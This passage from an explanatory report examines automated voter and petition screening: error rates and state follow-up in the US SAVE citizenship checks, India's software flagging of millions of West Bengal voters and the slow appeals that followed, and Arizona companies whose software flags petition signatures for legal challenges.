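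USCIS staff can correct some of these results. DHS's internal *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026) describes two steps after the automated search. An analyst first researches the person's records by hand. The office then uploads a copy of the person's immigration document, and the analyst looks further. A case created with only a Social Security number can't go to an analyst. SAVE instructs the office to close the case and start again with corrected data or an immigration number. The bulk upload also doesn't prompt offices to ask for a manual check, so a search of a whole voter roll relies mostly on the automated step.

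Before an office refuses someone because of an automated SAVE result, DHS requires it to complete the further checks that states agree to when they sign up, and to request a manual check if the person asks for one. But an office can skip these checks if it has another reason for its decision, and DHS gives the example of a person who doesn't respond to a follow-up request. If state law allows removal for not responding, a voter who never opens the letter could lose their registration without an analyst looking at the case.

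DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements “SAVE” Program* (2025) leaves the decision about who may vote to the agency that queried SAVE. USCIS returns the results to the state, which usually passes the flagged names to the counties, and the counties contact the voters.

The matching that DHS describes does not use machine learning. Software looks up a number and compares fields, and people do the rest. SAVE's error rate therefore does not show how well a language model would judge citizenship. However, a model given the same Social Security code would also be unable to detect that the person had since become a citizen. A model might be more useful for reading the naturalisation certificates and passports that voters send in reply.

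### Why naturalised citizens get flagged

Most of the citizens SAVE flags by mistake were probably born abroad. An immigrant who gets a Social Security number as a permanent resident is listed in the Social Security file as a noncitizen who is allowed to work. When that person naturalises, DHS has a record of it, but the Social Security file stays the same until somebody updates it. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, acknowledged in an interview with The Texas Tribune that the system can't always find the most current citizenship information.

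Here the record usually belongs to the right voter but is out of date, so better name matching would not help. In the double-voting data that Goel and colleagues studied, by contrast, the matching error arose when two people shared a name and birth date.

People who became citizens through a parent are even harder to confirm. A girl who arrives on a green card at age ten gets a Social Security number as a noncitizen. If her mother naturalises five years later while they live together, the girl generally becomes a citizen the same day, without applying. Her immigration file may still list her as a permanent resident. Before SAVE gained access to passport records, it could confirm her citizenship only if she had obtained a Certificate of Citizenship from USCIS or the State Department had passed on its decision on her passport. The newer search described in DHS's notice uses a passport number,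 which voter rolls rarely contain.

Officials have known about these gaps for years. The Brennan Center quotes a 2018 report in which the US Commission on Civil Rights warned that SAVE did not include all naturalised citizens or all those born abroad to American parents. The Social Security Administration has conceded in a letter that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship. According to its *Voting Rights Project* page, the Fair Elections Center, which litigates for voters, obtained the letter during a lawsuit against a state law that required officials to search SAVE.

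### How many of the flags are wrong

The broadest evidence comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, where Friedman and Orey work. It found that 22% of flags in four jurisdictions were wrong. The true share is higher if some citizens never answered their letters, because the data don't distinguish them from noncitizens who didn't answer. Nissenbaum reports that SAVE had mistakenly flagged hundreds of Americans. If they were all in the four jurisdictions, the 22% is based on roughly 1,000 to 4,500 flags. That is enough for a fairly precise figure there, though the share may be higher or lower in other states.

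Texas, which has published one of the largest results, flagged 2,724 of about 18 million registered voters, or 0.015%, according to the National Immigration Law Center, an immigrants' rights group (NILC, 2025). Nearly 600 of those flagged later turned out to be citizens, and officials referred 117 for investigation, leaving about 2,000 whose status is unclear. About 78% of the flags would be correct if the 117 and everyone whose status is unclear were noncitizens, and about 4% if only the 117 were.

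The known mistakes amount to about one for every 30,000 registered voters, a lower rate than the one in 19,000 needed for 95% precision in the million-applicant example. Texas still falls well short of 95% precision because it has so few noncitizens on its roll. Even if every unresolved flag is correct, the noncitizens found make up about 0.012% of registered voters, roughly an eighth of the share in the example.

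The risk of a false flag, one in 30,000 on average, is also spread unevenly. If a tenth of Texas voters were naturalised or had become citizens through a parent, and they received all the false flags, their risk would be about one in 3,000. The real share may be different, but a voter born in Texas faces almost none of this risk.

County results suggest that the statewide count of mistakes is too low. In Travis County, which includes most of Austin, SAVE flagged 97 people. The county told DHS that the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences, had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them, The Washington Times reported.

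| Place | People flagged | Known to be citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jurisdictions in the Bipartisan Policy Center study | Not stated | Not stated | 22% |
| Texas | 2,724 | Nearly 600 | About 22% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half | Over 50% |
| Duval County, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The county figures may not be representative, because Duval County had only three flags and counties with bad lists have more reason to complain to reporters. But Travis County's figure comes from checking the names against a second set of records, and the same check across Texas would probably have raised the number of confirmed citizens.

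In May 2026, Utah reported that a citizenship audit of more than 2 million voter records had found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens, together about one person in 40,000. Utah's figures reflect officials' conclusions about people's status, whereas the Texas figure of 2,724 counts everyone SAVE flagged. Texas therefore appears to have far more noncitizen voters than Utah partly because the two states counted different things.

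The Texas Tribune reported that in at least seven states, with about 35 million registered voters combined, SAVE had identified roughly 4,200 people (0.012%) as noncitizens, including those it flagged by mistake. By January 2026, USCIS had checked 49.5 million registrations nationally and DHS had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators. Any citizen wrongly included in those referrals could face a criminal inquiry as well as a letter from the county.

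Published totals can also include people who were never on the roll. In July 2026 DHS claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that, according to the secretary of state's office, most of these people had applied to register but were still "pending". The state had not accepted their applications, so they are poor evidence that noncitizens were getting through its checks.

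None of these figures measures how many noncitizens SAVE misses. Election offices follow up on the people it flags and have little reason to investigate the millions it clears. A noncitizen whom Social Security wrongly lists as a citizen would pass the automated search.

### What the 98% figure measures

USCIS has lowered its accuracy rate for manual reviews from 99% to 98%. Voters whose states supplied only a Social Security number can't get a manual review, so the rate doesn't apply to many flagged voters.

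The 98% figure would be a poor summary of the automated search in any case. If SAVE gave the wrong answer for 2% of Texas's 18 million voters, about 360,000 people would have a wrong result, yet it flagged only 2,724. SAVE wrongly flags far fewer than 2% of the people it searches. Rosemary Jenks, policy director at the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports stricter immigration enforcement, told the Washington Times, "I'm pretty happy with that for a government program". The 98% would be a respectable result for manual reviews, but the share of flags that were wrong in the Bipartisan Policy Center study was eleven times the 2% error rate that figure implies.

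Manual reviews also depend on reviewers' time and data. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) released a letter describing an anonymous whistleblower's allegations about a separate federal effort to find unlawful voters. According to the whistleblower, managers told USCIS fraud officers to investigate 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, and to accept the data they were given as accurate. The letter also describes pressure to enter likely false law enforcement records against people. The allegations concern fraud officers, not the analysts who handle SAVE cases. If they are accurate, this kind of human check would offer a flagged citizen little protection.

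### What states did with a flag

States used SAVE flags very differently. Missouri directed county officials to suspend the registrations of flagged voters, according to the Campaign Legal Center, so these voters were treated as ineligible by default instead of eligible. In Boone County, more than half of the 74 flags were wrong, so the instruction covered at least 38 citizens there.

In October 2025, Texas sent the 2,724 names to the counties and told them to investigate, leaving the voters on the roll in the meantime. A county could send a voter a notice giving them 30 days to prove citizenship, and cancel the registration if no proof arrived. This protects a citizen who reads the letter and has a passport or certificate at hand, but does much less for one who has moved or whose papers are with a relative in another state.

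The state could have cleared many people before any county wrote to them. Its election office told The Fulcrum, a news outlet, that it had not initially compared the list with the Department of Public Safety's records. Those records had already settled the question of citizenship for two thirds of the people flagged in Travis County. The comparison would have required nothing from voters and left the counties with fewer letters to send.

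Driver's licence records can also be out of date, since a person may get a licence as a permanent resident and naturalise the following year. States can avoid this problem by using the records only to clear people. Few people give up or lose their citizenship, so proof from 2019 that someone was a citizen is almost always still good in 2026, while proof that someone was a noncitizen may be out of date. A state that lets any reliable record of citizenship cancel a flag, and never lets an old record of noncitizenship confirm one, would remove many false flags while clearing very few noncitizens.

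Sending proof of citizenship to the county fixes a voter's registration but may not correct the federal record that caused the flag. DHS directs people who need to correct that record to write to USCIS or make an appointment, with proof of identity and supporting documents. USCIS may refer them to another agency if the mistake is in that agency's database. A voter whose Social Security record remains uncorrected could be flagged again the next time the state uploads its roll, unless the county or state keeps a list of people it has already cleared.

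### The case for using SAVE as a first screen

The Texas numbers show why the Bipartisan Policy Center found SAVE valuable as an initial screen. SAVE narrowed 18 million names to 2,724, few enough for staff to review individually, and as many as 78% of those flags may have been correct. An office checking names at random would have to review thousands to find one noncitizen.

Supporters can also point to Utah, where the audit found 27 noncitizens who should not have been registered. The audit also gave the state good evidence that very few noncitizens were registered, which could be useful both to people worried about noncitizen voting and to those who think the worry is exaggerated.

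Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expects SAVE to make little difference to how elections run and thinks it might make the rolls slightly more accurate. Richer is a Republican who used to oversee voter registration in Maricopa County, Arizona. Singh (2026), in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, a Brennan Center brief, warns that misuse of SAVE could disenfranchise Americans and erode trust in elections.

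The case for a first screen does not justify automatic removal. Even if 78% of flags are correct, removing everyone flagged makes sense only if a wrongful exclusion is considered less than about three and a half times as bad as a wrongful admission. In Boone County, where most of the flags were wrong, it would make sense only if a wrongful exclusion were considered the lesser harm.

### The lawsuit over the 2025 changes

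The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting organisation, and other groups sued DHS over the expanded system. One source of controversy was that DHS published its formal notice of the new Social Security searches on 31 October 2025, after states had already sent SAVE tens of millions of voter queries. Federal privacy law requires agencies to publish such notices so that people can learn what records the government keeps on them and how it uses those records.

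In June 2026 the federal court hearing *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* temporarily blocked the 2025 changes. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed them to take effect again. The November midterm elections were then less than six weeks away, and federal law generally bars states from running systematic programmes to remove voters from the rolls in the 90 days before a federal election.

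Election experts therefore expected the order to have little immediate effect, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). The administration's wider effort to find noncitizen voters had not led to enough removals to affect the midterms. But the 90-day limit does not stop an office from checking new applicants, and being wrongly flagged close to the registration deadline can harm them as much as a removal.

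## India's software list of doubtful voters

The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, has used software to question far more voters than SAVE has flagged in the United States, and much closer to an election. In June 2025 it began a Special Intensive Revision (SIR), which requires every voter to register again. The revision started in the state of Bihar and expanded that autumn to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal, which had 76.6 million registered voters according to the news site Asianet Newsable. In the first week of April 2026, officials there were still deciding who could stay on the roll, and voting began on 23 April.

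The Commission used the rolls of 2002 to 2004 as its baseline, from the last time it had rebuilt them in this way. Voters who could find themselves or a relative on the old roll counted as "mapped" and needed no documents. Everyone else was "unmapped" and had to bring one of 13 specified documents to a hearing. In West Bengal that applied to about 3.2 million people when the Commission published its draft roll on 16 December 2025. The Reporters' Collective, an investigative journalism group, writes that the Commission had expected this test to expose illegal migrants and found surprisingly few unmapped voters, even near the border with Bangladesh. The Commission then called in mapped voters whose family link contained what it termed a "logical discrepancy".

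### How the software compared families

Most public information about the software comes from the Reporters' Collective, whose reporters saw the officials' app in use, attended a training session and interviewed dozens of officials. The Commission has published no manual and did not answer the group's questions.

The software needed the old rolls in searchable form. West Bengal's were paper lists from 2002, mostly in Bengali script, so computers turned them into data and put the names into English letters. Nobody tested the results in detail in each state, and one senior official did not know whether the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60%. On 29 December, two days after the first notices went out, the state's election office admitted "sporadic errors" in an internal letter.

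Booth-level officers, who look after the voters of a single polling station, typed in the details from each voter's paper form, including the relative through whom the voter claimed a link to the old roll. The software checked that relative's name against the old entry and applied fixed rules to the family.

| Rule that triggered a flag | An eligible voter it would catch |
|---|---|
| The relative's name differs from the old entry | Someone who wrote "B.N. Rao" for a father listed as Bhanu Nath Rao |
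| More than six people name the same ancestor | Seven siblings who all name their father |
| A parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older | Someone born when their father was 46 |
| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | Someone whose grandmother and mother each had a child at 19 |
| The voter's gender does not fit the name | A woman with a name more common among men |

Accounts of the age-gap rules differed. Officials in Uttar Pradesh described a minimum gap of 18 years for parents and 50 for grandparents. SCC Online, a legal publisher, lists the categories before the Supreme Court in January 2026, with an upper limit for parents of 50 years instead of 45. A voter whose father was 47 at the birth would fail the check under the 45-year limit but pass under the 50-year limit.

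A difference in spelling was enough to get a voter flagged. Suppose Sunita Xalxo, an invented voter, belongs to the Oraon, a tribal community with members near West Bengal's border with Jharkhand. She names her father, Mangal Xalxo, as her link to the 2002 roll, where a clerk wrote the surname in Bengali script. The software converts the Bengali letters into English by their sound and gets "Khalkho". That spelling replaces two letters of "Xalxo" and adds two more, so even a program that allowed for one typing error would flag her. She now has to attend a hearing, although the old roll lists her father correctly.

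The surname is a real example from the Reporters' Collective. The software also flagged people who had shortened Mohammed to Md or Sheikh to Sk, and people who wrote Chatterjee where the old roll had Chattopadhyay, another form of the same name. A booth-level officer who knows the family could clear such a case in seconds.

The software matches records and applies fixed rules, and no published account mentions a language model. A language model would probably recognise most of these pairs of names as matches, but it would still rely on records with misread ages and typing errors.

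### Thirteen million flags

In mid-December the software's list included 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, 17% of the state's voters, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, 41%, according to internal records that the Reporters' Collective obtained. By comparison, SAVE flagged 0.015% of voters in Texas.

With so many voters flagged, most of the flags could be correct only if an extraordinarily large share of the people on the old rolls were ineligible. If 5% of the voters in Madhya Pradesh were ineligible and the software caught every one of them, about one flag in eight would be correct. One booth-level officer in Kolkata estimated that half of the people summoned from the officer's booth did not need to attend.

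The Commission at first told local officials in West Bengal to disregard minor errors. By 2 January the list had shrunk to 9.5 million, though nobody published an explanation of how the other cases were resolved. Officials told the press that only 2.4 million people would receive notices. The Commission then kept adding criteria to the software. By 19 January it had issued about 14.0 million notices, 13.6 million of them for logical discrepancies.

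Under Indian law, the electoral registration officer, who keeps the roll for one constituency, decides whether to question a voter. The Commission told the Supreme Court that these officers signed each notice after "application of mind" and that no notice was automatic. But two of the officers told the Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. At 4,000 notices in an eight-hour day, one person would have about seven seconds for each, and four people sharing the work would have under half a minute. A senior official in the state election office said that officers gave a command to print all the notices for an area, and would not say whether this counted as applying one's mind.

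Local officials also had reason to let every flag through. One booth-level officer delivered notices even when the difference was a single syllable, rather than risk being wrong. Research on how people defer to machines, discussed below, suggests that reviewers miss errors even with more time, but the volume of flags and the fear of blame would be enough to explain the result here.

By 24 January officials had prepared more than 15 million summonses and delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million people had attended a hearing. The final roll was due on 14 February. The Supreme Court had just ordered the Commission to display flagged voters' names at village and ward offices, give them ten more days, accept documents from a representative, and give each person a hearing and a receipt. The order made it easier to respond to a flag but did not reduce the number of people who had to respond.

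### Half a minute per document

Hearings stalled in February because the state government and the Commission disagreed over whether the officials the state had supplied were senior enough to decide the cases. In an order of 20 February in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between the two and handed the undecided cases to serving and retired district judges. By March more than 500 judicial officers from West Bengal and 200 from the neighbouring states of Odisha and Jharkhand were at work, the Court noted. They finished in the first week of April, having decided more than 6 million cases. About 2.7 million people lost their place on the roll as a result, according to International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

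The Week's *Supreme Court questions ECI's SIR framework, flags inconsistencies in Bengal voter revision* quotes Joymalya Bagchi, one of the Supreme Court judges hearing the case, acknowledging how hard it was to review so many documents: "If you go through 1000 documents a day, 70% accuracy may be excellent." At that rate, an eight-hour day with no breaks leaves just under 29 seconds for each document.

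The reported pace is consistent with Bagchi's remark. Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals For Voter Revision* reported that the officers were clearing nearly 200,000 cases a day at the end of March. With 700 officers, that is about 285 cases each, or 100 seconds per case. At Bagchi's rate, checking three or four papers from one voter would take all of that time.

Nobody measured the 70%, but it is possible to work out what it would mean. Suppose the officers were right about 70% of the eligible people and 70% of the ineligible ones. They struck off about 45% of the people before them (2.7 million of 6 million). If *x* is the share who really were ineligible, then

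0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.45

which gives *x* = 37.5%. On these assumptions about 1.1 million of the 2.7 million people struck off were eligible voters, and the officers also left some 675,000 ineligible people on the roll.

### Why the published counts differ

Press reports of deletions in West Bengal range from 2.7 million to 9 million. The Wire uses the larger figure, which combines two groups. LiveLaw, a legal news site, reported that about 6.3 million names had been removed by the time the Commission published its roll on 28 February. These were mostly people whom officials had listed as dead, absent or registered twice, and more than 5.8 million of them were already missing from the December draft, according to a petition described in The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). The judicial officers then removed the other 2.7 million.

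| Count for West Bengal | People | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before the revision | 76.6 million | Asianet Newsable |
| Software list, mid-December | 13.1 million | The Reporters' Collective |
| Software list, 2 January | 9.5 million | The Reporters' Collective, citing The Hindu |
| Notices issued by 19 January | 14.0 million | SCC Online |
| Summonses prepared by 24 January | Over 15 million | The Reporters' Collective |
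| Names gone by the February roll | About 6.3 million | LiveLaw |
| Cases the judicial officers decided | Over 6 million | Supreme Court of India |
| Names struck off in those cases | About 2.7 million | International IDEA |

Some of the remaining differences come from the dates, since the software's criteria kept changing. Others look like mistakes. Asianet Newsable reports that the new roll of 70.5 million people excludes those whose cases were undecided. But the drop of 6.2 million from 76.6 million roughly matches the number already removed, so the 6 million undecided cases must still have been included. Subtracting the 2.7 million leaves an electorate of about 67.8 million.

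### Voting while an appeal was pending

In March the Supreme Court ordered appeal tribunals, and on 20 March the Commission announced 19 of them, headed by former chief justices and senior judges. On 6 April, when the judicial officers were about to finish, the tribunals still had no common procedure, and the Court asked for one by the next day. The tribunals opened on 13 April. By then, voters who had lost their registration and objectors who wanted others removed had filed more than 3.4 million appeals.

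West Bengal voted in two phases, on 23 and 29 April. On 13 April the Supreme Court of India ordered the Commission to restore voters to the roll if they won their appeals by 21 April for the first phase or 27 April for the second. To decide every appeal by 27 April, each tribunal would have had to settle about 12,000 a day. Around the time of the vote, Deccan Herald reported that the tribunals had decided 139 appeals and that 2.7 million people were still waiting.

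The Court refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. It reasoned that a registered voter is normally presumed eligible, but that a decision by neutral judges displaces this presumption. It added that if a pending appeal restored a person's vote, objectors could equally ask that an appeal suspend the vote of someone the officers had cleared.

The first argument depends on how reliable the decisions were, and a judge on the same bench had treated 70% accuracy as a good result. The second is weaker, because a court can let everyone on the old roll keep voting until a final decision. That protects both the people the officers struck off and those objectors want removed, though some ineligible people vote in the meantime. If excluding an eligible voter is 20 times as bad as letting an ineligible person vote, and 37.5% of these people were ineligible, as worked out above, letting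 all of them vote would plainly have been the lesser harm. Even if the two errors were equally bad, it would have been slightly better than striking off the 2.7 million if at least 1.5 million of them were eligible.

Counsel told the Court that some of the people running the election could not vote in it, and the Chief Justice replied that they should go to the tribunals. In June, weeks after a new government took office, the Court granted an early hearing to a 75-year-old advocate from Murshidabad, a district on the Bangladeshi border, who in its view appeared to be a "genuine bona fide citizen".

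### Deletions and winning margins

Two weeks after the second day of voting, a lawyer for the Trinamool Congress, the party that had governed the state, argued that the winning margin in at least 31 constituencies was smaller than the number of disputed deletions. Supreme Court Observer's *Deleted voters outnumber victory margins, petitioners argue* reports one of the lawyer's examples, in which the candidate lost by 862 votes and 5,550 deleted voters had appealed. *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion* (Jain, 2026) reports more examples that the lawyer gave at a hearing in August, including a seat that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, won by 401 votes after 8,785 deletions.

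A margin smaller than the number of deletions is necessary for the deletions to have changed the winner, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose *N* eligible people lost their vote and all of them would have voted for one of the two leading candidates. The loser would have overcome a margin *m* only by winning more than

(1 + *m*/*N*)/2

of their votes. That is 58% in the first example and 52% in the second. In a third example from Murshidabad, with a margin of 15,000 and 27,000 deletions, it is 78%. The real thresholds are higher, because some of the people deleted had died or moved away and others would have stayed at home.

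Bagchi made a similar point in August, saying that the number of people who had appealed their deletion mattered and that a comparison with those who had accepted it would be academic. The party's lawyer answered that the Commission had not released appeals by constituency. The Chief Justice asked whether the Court could order fresh elections. Counsel for the Commission had already pointed to the ordinary remedy, an election petition filed after the result. Candidates had filed petitions in only some of the 31 seats. An election petition is also the remedy for a candidate whose nomination an official wrongly rejects, as discussed below.

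### Who the software flagged most

The flags for logical discrepancies clustered in Malda and Murshidabad, Muslim-majority districts on the Bangladeshi border, according to the Reporters' Collective. Kolkata Port, where Muslims make up nearly half of the electorate, had the most flags of any constituency in the state capital. Civil society groups and experts warned that the deletions fell disproportionately on Muslims and other minorities, International IDEA reports. The Trinamool Congress's lawyer told the Court that officials had targeted one community.

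The data on unmapped voters count against illegal registration as an explanation for the concentration of doubtful voters in a border district, though the Commission would expect to find it there. Malda and Murshidabad had low shares of unmapped voters, meaning that most residents could trace themselves or a relative to the 2002 roll. That would be surprising if many had arrived recently.

The rules could have produced the pattern without anyone intending it. Abbreviations such as Md and Sk are common in Muslim names, and the limit of six people per ancestor flags large families. The name check also flagged Bengali Hindus called Chatterjee, so the errors were not confined to minorities. District figures cannot show how much of the gap the spelling rules caused. A breakdown of the flags by rule and constituency could, but the Commission has withheld it from the public.

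### The Commission's defence and the court's ruling

The Commission defends the revision as a routine check of the roll's integrity, with adequate safeguards. It argues that it has a constitutional duty to verify citizenship because only citizens may vote, and that no thorough revision had taken place for more than 20 years. Some of the problems it describes are real. The Reporters' Collective, a persistent critic, found about 1.4 million suspected duplicate registrations on Bihar's final roll and confirmed several on the ground.

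The Commission also told the Supreme Court that the judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases before them, according to Roy (2026), *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*. That percentage covers only the roughly 6 million cases that reached the officers. Even if every name removed after the December draft belonged to an ineligible person who had received a notice, only about 3.2 million of the 14.0 million notices, or 23%, were correct flags. The software could have been more accurate only if the officers had cleared many ineligible people. The Commission believes they did, and its appeals against voters whom the officers cleared will test that belief.

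The Commission's own earlier evidence weakens its defence. From 2018 to 2023 it used a different program, based on machine learning, to find people registered twice by comparing names, relatives, addresses, ages and photographs. On 24 November 2025 it told the Supreme Court that the accuracy of this program's results was "variable" and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission resumed using the program for the revision eight days later and added the family-matching software in December. The Commission had told the Court that it remained open to better tools, but nobody has published a test showing that either program was a better tool.

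Bagchi also questioned whether the Commission had followed its own rules. Its original notification had excused people on the 2002 roll from producing documents, but officials in West Bengal were rejecting voters over that roll. Counsel answered that voters still had to prove they were the people listed in 2002, and Bagchi replied that the Commission was "improvising" on its earlier position.

On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision (International IDEA gives 28 May, but LiveLaw reported the ruling a day earlier). The petitioners had argued that the revision risked mass exclusion and that demanding papers amounted to an inquiry into citizenship, which was outside the Commission's powers. The judges found that the constitution and the electoral statutes gave the Commission this power and that the procedure served free and fair elections. But Supreme Court Observer's *Revision of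 Electoral Rolls in Bihar* shows that the case concerned Bihar, and Bihar's revision had no list of logical discrepancies. The Court therefore decided that the Commission may rebuild a roll from scratch, but left open whether the West Bengal software was accurate enough to use.

### What the tribunals have found

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals. In 75,443 of them (91%), the voter ended up on the roll, according to an official reply to a member of parliament described in Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR*. None of these people had been able to vote in April.

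The 91% may not show how often deleted voters won their appeals, because the reply combines their appeals with appeals against other people's inclusion and counts a voter who survives an objection as included. People with urgent cases and good documents probably got the earliest hearings, so later appeals may succeed less often. If 91% of all appeals by deleted voters succeeded, about 2 million of the 2.7 million deletions would have been wrong. The reply is evidence of at most 75,443 wrongful deletions, or 3% of the total.

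The number of deleted voters who appealed was disputed. At the August hearing, counsel for the petitioners put it at 700,000 and told the judges that the other 3.1 million appeals came from the Commission and from objectors. In September the Commission said that deleted voters had filed 2.2 million appeals and that the other 1.6 million challenged inclusions, according to Jain (2026), in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (a lakh is 100,000). The Court has since used the 2.2 million figure, which suggests that about four in five of the people the judicial officers struck off have appealed. In October the Commission defended the 1.6 million appeals by citing the Court's own orders, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals*.

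The slow pace of appeals is now the main obstacle for voters who were wrongly removed. Between 13 April and 7 August the tribunals decided about 710 appeals a day. At that rate the 2.2 million appeals by deleted voters alone would take more than eight years. Counsel had told the Court that voters feared a wait of four years. To finish within a year, India would need about 160 tribunals working at the same pace as the 19. Some of the people waiting also say they don't know what they have to disprove. Five of them told the Court in October that the judicial officers had removed them for logical discrepancies without notice or a reasoned order (Jain, 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*).

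People removed from the rolls may have lost more than their vote. Counsel described voters who had lost access to subsidised food, and a student who ranked high in the national medical entrance examination but could not get a certificate of residence, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC directs ECI to disclose status of pending appeals*. The Chief Justice said that deletion should not have such "ripple effects", but the Court has limited the case to the rolls.

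On 23 November 2026 the Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and to postpone appeals against inclusion, which it did not consider urgent. Roy's *West Bengal SIR* reported that it also ordered the Commission to increase the number of tribunals. In April the bench had reasoned as if the two kinds of appeal deserved equal treatment, but the Court now accepts that a person shut out of the roll has more to lose from delay. The order still does not let anyone vote while waiting. The tribunals are to start with appeals from Kolkata, where city elections are due in December. Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* reported that counsel told the Court more than 200,000 people there had lost their registration. At the summer's pace, hearing that many appeals would take about nine months.

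## Software that looks for invalid petition signatures in Arizona

In West Bengal the election authority ran the software, but in Arizona a petition's opponents usually use it. A candidate's rival, or a group that opposes a proposed law, hires a company to look for invalid signatures on the petition and then asks a court to strike them out.

### Who checks a petition

Candidates for the state legislature, statewide office and Congress qualify for an Arizona primary by collecting voters' signatures. Each signer must be registered in the right district, belong to the candidate's party or to none, and write a legible name, address and date. No official checks any of this when the candidate files. In Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review*, the Republican election lawyer Tim La Sota says someone could write "Mickey Mouse" 5,000 times and still reach the ballot if nobody sued. Any voter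 can sue, but only within ten days of the filing deadline.

A candidate's default status is therefore "qualified". In 2024 opponents challenged 21 candidates, of whom 11 withdrew, two lost in court and eight stayed on the ballot. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that lawsuits removed 12 candidates in 2026, while 10 survived. One of the 12, a state senate candidate, was one signature short. When a candidate is that close to the minimum, wrongly flagging one valid signature can end the candidacy.

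Other states make officials check petition signatures. In Cranston, Rhode Island, clerks compare every signature with the voter database, which takes 30 to 60 seconds each. Page (2026), in *As RI elections officials race to certify signatures by deadline*, reports that the clerks accepted about 7,350 signatures and rejected up to 2,000 in eight working days.

Arizona officials check the signatures on petitions for citizen initiatives, which are laws or constitutional amendments proposed by voters. A new law needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 15%. The Secretary of State, the state's chief election official, first removes defective sheets and incomplete entries. County recorders, who keep the voter rolls, then examine a random 5% of the remaining signatures. Officials use the share accepted, called the validity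 rate, to estimate how many signatures in the whole petition are valid. Meanwhile, opponents can examine every signature themselves and sue over any they consider invalid.

### How the review software works

Signafide, the best-known company in this business, started in 2018. Its co-founder Kory Langhofer is an election lawyer who represents people challenging petitions. He told the news site Arizona Agenda that there are about 40 ways to disqualify a signature, and that reviewers used to check for them on paper printouts and type the results into a spreadsheet.

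The company now gets scans of the petition sheets from the Secretary of State and loads them into its system. The software flags signatures and circulators (the people who collect signatures) that may not qualify, and human reviewers examine each flag. Langhofer says at least two people check a report before the company marks a signature as invalid.

Software helps most with finding duplicate signatures. A petition with 400,000 signatures contains about 80 billion pairs, far too many for people to compare. Matching each entry to the voter roll makes the task manageable, because two entries that match the same voter are probably duplicates. Signafide's court exhibits from 2024 printed the voter's registration details beneath each handwritten entry. A father and son with the same name and address could still look like one person signing twice.

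Signafide calls its software machine learning, and neither Signafide nor its competitors are reported to use a language model. Langhofer says the software has never been more than an aid to human reviewers and still fails on poor handwriting and misspellings. A language model that reads images could do some of the reading, but it would have to deal with the same smudged addresses and pairs of relatives.

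### Veracity Petitions and the four dropped lawsuits

Two election lawyers at the firm Snell & Wilmer launched a competitor, Veracity Petitions, in 2024. That April, plaintiffs dropped four lawsuits that relied on its software. Lawyers for the candidates had found that most of the supposedly invalid signatures were valid, and reports from the Maricopa County Recorder's Office supported that finding.

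Arizona Capitol Times gives figures for two of the challenges. In the second, against the congressional candidate Marlene Galán-Woods, it reports 820 challenged signatures. Fronteras Desk's *Legal challenge dropped against Democrat running for Schweikert's seat* reports 840, of which the county found 391 invalid. Both accounts give 449 valid signatures, which equals 840 minus 391, so 840 is probably right.

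| Case | Signatures challenged | Found valid | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 103 | 77 | 25% |
| Galán-Woods, using 820 | 820 | 449 | 45% |
| Galán-Woods, using 840 | 840 | 449 | 47% |

These results are worse than they look, because invalid signatures are common. Clerks in Cranston rejected about a fifth of signatures, and Arizona counties reject about a quarter of those they sample from initiatives. With a base rate of 25%, the screen from the million-applicant example would have a flag precision of 97% instead of 9%. Flagging signatures at random would give a precision of 25%, which is what the challengers achieved in the first case. The Galán-Woods challenge did better than chance, since only about 16% of the signatures on that petition are known to have been invalid.

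Galán-Woods needed 1,495 signatures and had 2,082 left after the county's review. Even if all 840 challenged signatures had been invalid, about 1,630 would have remained, so the lawsuit also depended on its claims about circulators, the people who collect signatures. A felony conviction can bar someone from being a circulator, which invalidates every signature they collected. The plaintiffs said two circulators, who had collected 241 signatures between them, were barred for this reason. But one had been indicted and never convicted, and the other had regained the right to vote. The campaign could not disprove a similar claim about a third circulator, who had collected 205 signatures.

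The plaintiffs had also accused Galán-Woods of claiming to have collected signatures at events the candidate did not attend. The campaign answered with photographs, invitations and sworn statements from signers. Michigan refused to consider this kind of evidence in a case discussed below. Galán-Woods's lawyer, Andy Gaona, blamed the "abject failure" of the software, but the plaintiffs had sworn under penalty of perjury that their complaint was true, so people had missed the errors too. Gaona offered to forgo legal fees in return for a written apology. The plaintiffs said they were "sorry for the inconvenience caused" but had acted in good faith, and the campaign didn't pursue the fees. Veracity Petitions is still in business. According to its website, lawyers and reviewers validate the results before it issues a report.

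### The Protect Education Act

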